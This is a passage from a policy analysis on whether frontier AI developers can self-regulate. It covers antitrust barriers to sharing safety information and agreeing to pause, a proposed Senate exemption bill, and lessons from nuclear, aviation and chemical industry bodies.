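AI developers can probably share much of their safety information lawfully, but their lawyers cannot be sure where the limits are. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. This is too slow for a researcher who wants to warn a competitor about a flaw right away.

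The FMF's director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify model copying, and had not discussed how to counter it. This helps explain why the information sharing that Bloomberg reported was aimed only at detection. Detecting a suspicious customer is fairly safe under antitrust law, but an agreement to cut that customer off could look like a boycott.

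Federal officials have given mixed signals. ProMarket reports that the two agencies began a public inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026. In April the administration promised to help companies coordinate against copying. The same month, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

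Companies may also exaggerate the problem, since they would benefit from an exemption even if they didn't need one. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI responded to a proposal for joint safety work by writing that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption".

### Agreeing to slow down

An agreement to slow down is legally much riskier than an exchange of warnings. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a court could treat such a pause as an agreement between competitors to limit output, which is normally illegal per se.

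The legal risk depends on how the pause is arranged. If each developer decides for itself to pause when its model fails a safety test, there is no agreement and little risk, but a developer that pauses alone mostly falls behind its rivals. The risk is greatest if developers sign a contract to pause together. A middle option is for each developer to hire the same auditor under a separate contract and let the auditor trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

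The five-firm example suggests that a pause needs monitoring and penalties, or members will cheat. But these features also make the pause easier to attack in court. Felstead points out that a plaintiff would use commitments, monitoring and penalties to prove that an agreement exists.

Companies that agree to a pause might not be able to defend it in court by arguing that it makes people safer. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, since the people in danger are mostly not customers. But few company lawyers would want to test this in court, because winning plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If a court found that a pause had cost 20 million subscribers $5 a month each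 for six months, their losses would be $600 million and the damages would be $1.8 billion.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), claiming that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of the subscriptions. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei had anticipated this legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations.

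The subscribers have one advantage over X: if their claim is true, they got a worse product for the same price, which is a conventional antitrust injury. But they may find it harder to prove an agreement, because publicly endorsing a slowdown is not the same as promising a rival to slow down.

### The proposed exemption

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would protect both kinds of cooperation. The bill follows a precedent from cybersecurity. In 2014, the two antitrust agencies said that sharing information about cyberattacks was generally acceptable, but companies stayed cautious, and Congress passed an explicit exemption in 2015.

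The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information and assistance in good faith on listed risks. These include help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control, and theft or copying by hostile countries. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training or release of a model if they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

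If three developers wanted to hold back models with a new hacking ability for 60 days, they would have to describe the specific risk and the scope of the delay, but they would not need approval. If sued, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was essentially their only purpose. The attorney general could ask a court to stop the delay if it was likely to increase the overall danger, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

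These are sensible safeguards, but the bill has weaknesses. The government would have to keep the notices confidential, so the public might never learn that leading developers had agreed to stop, or why. The bill explicitly bans companies from using the exemption for price-fixing or boycotts when they share information, but not when they agree on delays, where the main safeguard would be the test of the companies' purpose. That test is also hard to apply to model copying, because a company that stops copying protects its revenue as well as public safety. Finally, the bill would allow developers to agree to a pause but would not make them keep to the agreement.

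Two people who developed an earlier version of the proposal wrote Just Security's article supporting the bill, so they are not disinterested, but the article makes a strong case that uncertainty discourages useful work. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at defined thresholds, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, but considers this the least likely solution in the near term.

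Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), but it had not become law by mid-September. After AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a wider exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, the administration accused them of "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

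### The threat to AI developers in late 2026

The most immediate threat to AI developers comes from the executive branch. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which kept both models off the market for 18 days. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

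An October analysis in Lawfare called this a licensing system in practice. Few of its rules have been published, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The civil liberties objection applies here too, because a company cannot easily challenge a requirement that officials describe as voluntary.

In terms of the *pL* condition, the penalty is enormous and can arrive within a day, but its probability does not clearly depend on how safely a developer behaves, let alone on which industry bodies it has joined. Anthropic belonged to the FMF and had signed the EU's AI code, and neither protected it. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had classified the company as a "supply chain risk" after Amodei resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A developer could reasonably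 conclude that the government may punish it for having too few safeguards or for insisting on too many. That gives it a stronger reason to stay on good terms with officials than to improve its safety practices.

The threat from Congress is broader and slower. A bipartisan House draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill. Disputes about how far to go arose in Senate talks on the bill that *Disagreements reemerge in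 bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) called the most likely to advance that year. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

Some developers are asking for regulation, which complicates the idea of regulation as a threat. Amodei wants the June order to go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, replied that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences, and that models would have to wait for approval while China moved ahead (Fortune, 2026).

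A company that supports regulation may still oppose the strictest version. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and it would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said that part was imprecise and promised to rewrite it. A company that drafts its own bill can reduce the threat of strict regulation without waiting to see whether voluntary measures are enough.

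The harshest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems that show listed warning signs, and pause advanced development. It has little chance of passing soon, but even a small chance could affect companies' decisions. If a ban would cost a firm 10,000, rather than the 100 in the earlier example, safety spending would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a ban by just over 0.06 percentage points, rather than just over six. The firm will spend the money on lobbying instead if it thinks that would reduce the chance of a ban more than safety work would.

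## How far the comparison with AI holds

Platforms and AI developers deal with the same governments and the same competition law, but they differ in at least seven ways that affect self-regulation. Four make self-regulation harder for AI developers, two make it easier, and one has mixed effects. Nuclear operators, airlines and chemical manufacturers offer alternative precedents, and the data on the chemical industry are much better than the data on platforms.

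### Harm that may happen only once

People see bad posts every day, and a platform that neglects them soon gets complaints from users, journalists and advertisers. The worst harms from AI, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon, may happen once or never. This makes self-regulation harder, because a clean record is weak evidence that a developer is careful. If a careless developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.5% chance, their chances of a clean record after five years are about 90% and 98%.

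*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one accident could ruin the whole AI industry's reputation. This gives developers a reason to watch one another, but industries have often acted only after an accident. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of American drug approval, which became mandatory only after a medicine containing sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is a partial exception, because industry leaders supported federal certification in 1926, believing that aeroplanes would not succeed commercially without it. Their customers were the people at risk and could refuse to fly, whereas many victims of an AI disaster would not be customers.

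### Dangers that nobody has listed yet

GIFCT's members search for copies of files already identified, whereas AI developers have to discover what each new model can do. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that capabilities change quickly, so what an audit before release must test keeps changing, and that experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. Both problems make a common standard harder to write and enforce.

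They also make sharing more valuable. If five developers each have an independent 30% chance of finding a particular weakness, there is an 83% chance that at least one will find it. A developer that hears from the other four is therefore far better protected than one working alone.

### The company's own product

Platforms mostly moderate what other people write, whereas an AI developer trains the system that writes the answer, so it has more control over any harm and less excuse for it. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, adds that the most advanced AI systems also make decisions and act, which increases the harm they could do.

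However, outsiders can see less of how AI developers moderate content. Appel observes that removing a post is usually a visible decision, whereas developers of generative AI do much of their moderation before the user sees anything. Meta's users could send the Oversight Board more than half a million cases in a year because they knew which posts were in dispute. Someone who gets a bland answer from a chatbot may never learn that its developer trained it to avoid a better one.

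### Free speech law

The US Constitution prevents lawmakers from banning most disinformation or praise of terrorists, so American platforms had little reason to fear legislation on those subjects. Courts can block even disclosure rules, as a federal appeals court did in 2024 with parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they moderated hate speech and disinformation.

A rule that developers must protect their models from theft, or test whether the models help with weapons, restricts speech much less than a rule on posts does. Lawmakers can therefore threaten AI developers with regulation more credibly than they can threaten platforms, which should make self-regulation easier to sustain. California already has SB 53, and in November 2026 it unveiled proposals that included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still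 work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The threat is less credible for rules on what a chatbot may say about politics, which would raise many of the same constitutional problems as rules on posts.

### Few developers, in a race

GIFCT has 44 members, while only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Small groups agree more easily, which is an advantage for an AI industry body, but each defection also does more damage.

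A developer that holds back a model loses sales to its rivals, whereas removing a terrorist video costs a platform almost nothing. The research organisation RAND cites competitive pressure as a reason to doubt that self-regulation is adequate even for AI security.

The race may also intensify. Hashim and colleagues describe growing fears that AI will soon be able to train a more powerful successor without human help, possibly by the summer of 2027. In an ordinary market, a developer that waits three months loses roughly three months' sales. If AI speeds up its own development, a rival could use those three months to build a permanent lead. This is probably the most important of the seven differences, because developers would lose more by holding back just as models become more dangerous.

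### Models beyond any club's reach

Open-weight and foreign models make self-regulation harder for AI developers than obscure websites do for GIFCT. As in the earlier example of eight developers, criminals can use models that the industry body doesn't cover.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI systems while people are using them. Commercial providers already had the basic technology for 15 of them in production. None was adequate against a highly capable state running its own model.

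### Nuclear power: inspection with consequences

The US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Around the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors, run by 26 utilities, every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

INPO has no legal authority over the utilities and relies on peer pressure and shared experience, as GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) explains. But a bad evaluation has consequences. INPO sent its reports to the industry's mutual insurer, and inspectors from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had to read them. A presentation published by the think tank CSIS lists higher or lower insurance costs among the effects of a plant's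 rating. King and Lenox report that by 2000 INPO had twice shown its findings to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that INPO got a plant owner's two most senior executives dismissed by leaking damning information to the regulator.

Federal law gives each reactor licensee a further stake in the others' safety. Reddy, writing about insurance for AI, explains that after a major accident every licensee may have to pay an additional premium. If 100 reactors shared a $5 billion bill equally, licensees would owe $50 million per reactor, however careful they had been.

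*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the United States has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, and the NRC's chair gives INPO much of the credit. INPO's own effect is hard to isolate, because the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979 and every utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, which leaves no non-members for comparison. There have also been near misses, including one in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. INPO and the NRC had both missed the corrosion.

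INPO is now struggling to attract new companies, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Several others said they might join later, and most have yet to build a reactor. Still, even a voluntary body with INPO's advantages can't assume that new companies will join.

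### Aviation: reporting without punishment

In the 1950s, only 20% of Americans were willing to fly, and there were 14 or 15 major airline accidents a year. By 1991 there were four or five a year, even though airlines operated ten to twenty times as many flights, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied other dangerous industries for lessons. The risk per flight had fallen by more than 95%.

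Confidential reporting can explain only part of the improvement in aviation safety, because pilots did not begin sending reports to NASA until 1976. Better aircraft, radar and federal rules also made flying safer. Reporting succeeds partly because a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty, and because it supplements a mandatory system in which separate public bodies investigate crashes and enforce the rules.

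### Chemicals: a club without inspectors

American chemical manufacturers created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. At the time of King and Lenox's study, the trade association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

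King and Lenox used government data on toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards.

The second finding is less certain than it sounds. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left Responsible Care during the period. The safer conclusion is that they found no evidence that the program helped its members improve.

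A later and more damning study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so this amounted to nearly four years of lost progress.

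The programme made outside certification mandatory in 2005. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared members with similar non-members among 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that AI audits will improve safety merely because an outsider certifies them.

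### Which conditions the FMF has

| Condition | INPO | Aviation reporting | Responsible Care before 2005 | FMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accident can hurt the whole industry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Outsiders inspect each company | INPO's teams and the NRC | Federal inspectors and crash investigators | Not under the programme | Not under the FMF |
| A public body sees the shared information | Yes | Yes | It saw emissions, but not through the programme | No published arrangement |
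| Poor conduct has a price | Insurance costs, pressure from peers, referral to the NRC | Federal penalties | Mild pressure from peers | No published penalties |
| Safety competes directly with sales | Less than in most industries | Not when a pilot reports a mistake | Often | Often, when it delays a model |

All three older industries had a shared reputation to protect, so this motive cannot be enough by itself. Nuclear power and aviation also had outside inspection and a regulator that could act on the findings. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who described the NRC as INPO's "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the companies and know enough to judge them.

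The FMF's advantages are its small membership, its narrow focus on safety and its policy against lobbying. The oil spill commission found that the American Petroleum Institute's work as the oil industry's main lobbyist had compromised its safety standards. One industry representative described those standards as the "lowest common denominator".

The Frontier Model Forum has no inspections, penalties or published link to a regulator. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also kept its reports from the public, arguing that publicity would make utilities less candid, and GAO, the US congressional auditor, criticised the resulting loss of public information. But Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors could read those reports. INPO's success therefore supports keeping reports from the public, but not from the regulator.

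Some of the missing conditions may come from outside the FMF. The EU's AI Office can investigate most FMF members, though not through the FMF. Four of the six members also signed the White House plan of September 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The audits would give them an outside check, but the plan is only "morally binding", according to the headline of Duball's report, so a bad audit need not have consequences.

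The FMF, which is a little over three years old, could also grow stronger with age. According to CSIS's presentation, some of INPO's members challenged it in its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more authority. However, INPO's members had just lived through Three Mile Island and faced less competition than AI developers do.

### Does the platform comparison mislead?

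The best argument against the comparison is that platforms struggled because people disagree about which speech is harmful. People do agree that a model shouldn't help build a biological weapon, just as they agree that a reactor shouldn't melt down. On this view, disputes over protest slogans and fact-checkers teach us little about AI safety, and we can learn more from industries that agree on what counts as a disaster. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) takes this approach, drawing eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power for the FMF and similar bodies, and concludes that voluntary initiatives can be useful.

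But disagreement about speech explains only part of the platforms' record. Signatories of the disinformation code never hired the outside reviewer they had promised, and they left required figures out of their reports. Neither failure had much to do with defining disinformation. Chemical companies that joined their industry's self-regulation program also did no better than non-members on toxic emissions, even though hardly anyone defends such emissions. People who agree that a disaster should be prevented may still disagree about how great the risk is. Anthropic and the US government both wanted to prevent cyberattacks, yet they clashed over how much a jailbreak of Fable 5 mattered.

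The nuclear precedent also supports regulation more clearly than self-regulation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who draw on it for domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic. Many of the ideas they borrow, such as making developers prove that risks are below a set limit or holding operators liable for accidents, need a state to enforce them.

The platform record is a reasonable guide to whether companies in voluntary bodies will accept outside checks, pay their share and stay when membership becomes inconvenient. It is less useful for predicting how well the technical work will go, since GIFCT's success in matching known videos is almost no evidence that AI developers will recognise a dangerous capability in time.

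### Three famous cases and no control group

GIFCT, the Oversight Board and the disinformation code are among the best-known attempts at self-regulation by platforms, but they aren't necessarily typical. Researchers pay less attention to schemes that do routine work well, and schemes that collapse early leave little to study.

The reasons companies adopt such schemes also distort comparisons between companies with and without them. Nash found that trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considered unsafe or untrustworthy. Those industries might look worse than others even if every code worked. Meta similarly created its Board when its reputation was poor, so comparing Meta with a less troubled platform would not isolate the Board's effect.

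Three cases are a small sample. If half of all voluntary schemes failed to let outsiders check compliance, three chosen at random would all fail one time in eight. These three also provide less evidence than three unrelated schemes would, because Meta takes part in all of them, and X left both GIFCT and the disinformation code after Elon Musk bought the company.

The chemical studies show how much a control group matters. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over King and Lenox's study period, so someone who looked only at Responsible Care's members could easily have credited the programme with their improvement. Nobody has comparable data on platforms inside and outside GIFCT or the disinformation code. Even with thousands of facilities to compare, King and Lenox warned that they had studied only a "single case", one programme in one industry.

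Researchers can sometimes learn more by comparing how the same companies perform under different rules. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore oil and gas workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The oil spill commission took this as evidence that regulation and safety culture mattered more than the inherent danger of drilling. This comparison would be harder to make for AI, because developers sell much the same models in Europe and the United States. A European rule may change how they build a model for everyone, leaving researchers no unaffected version to compare it with.
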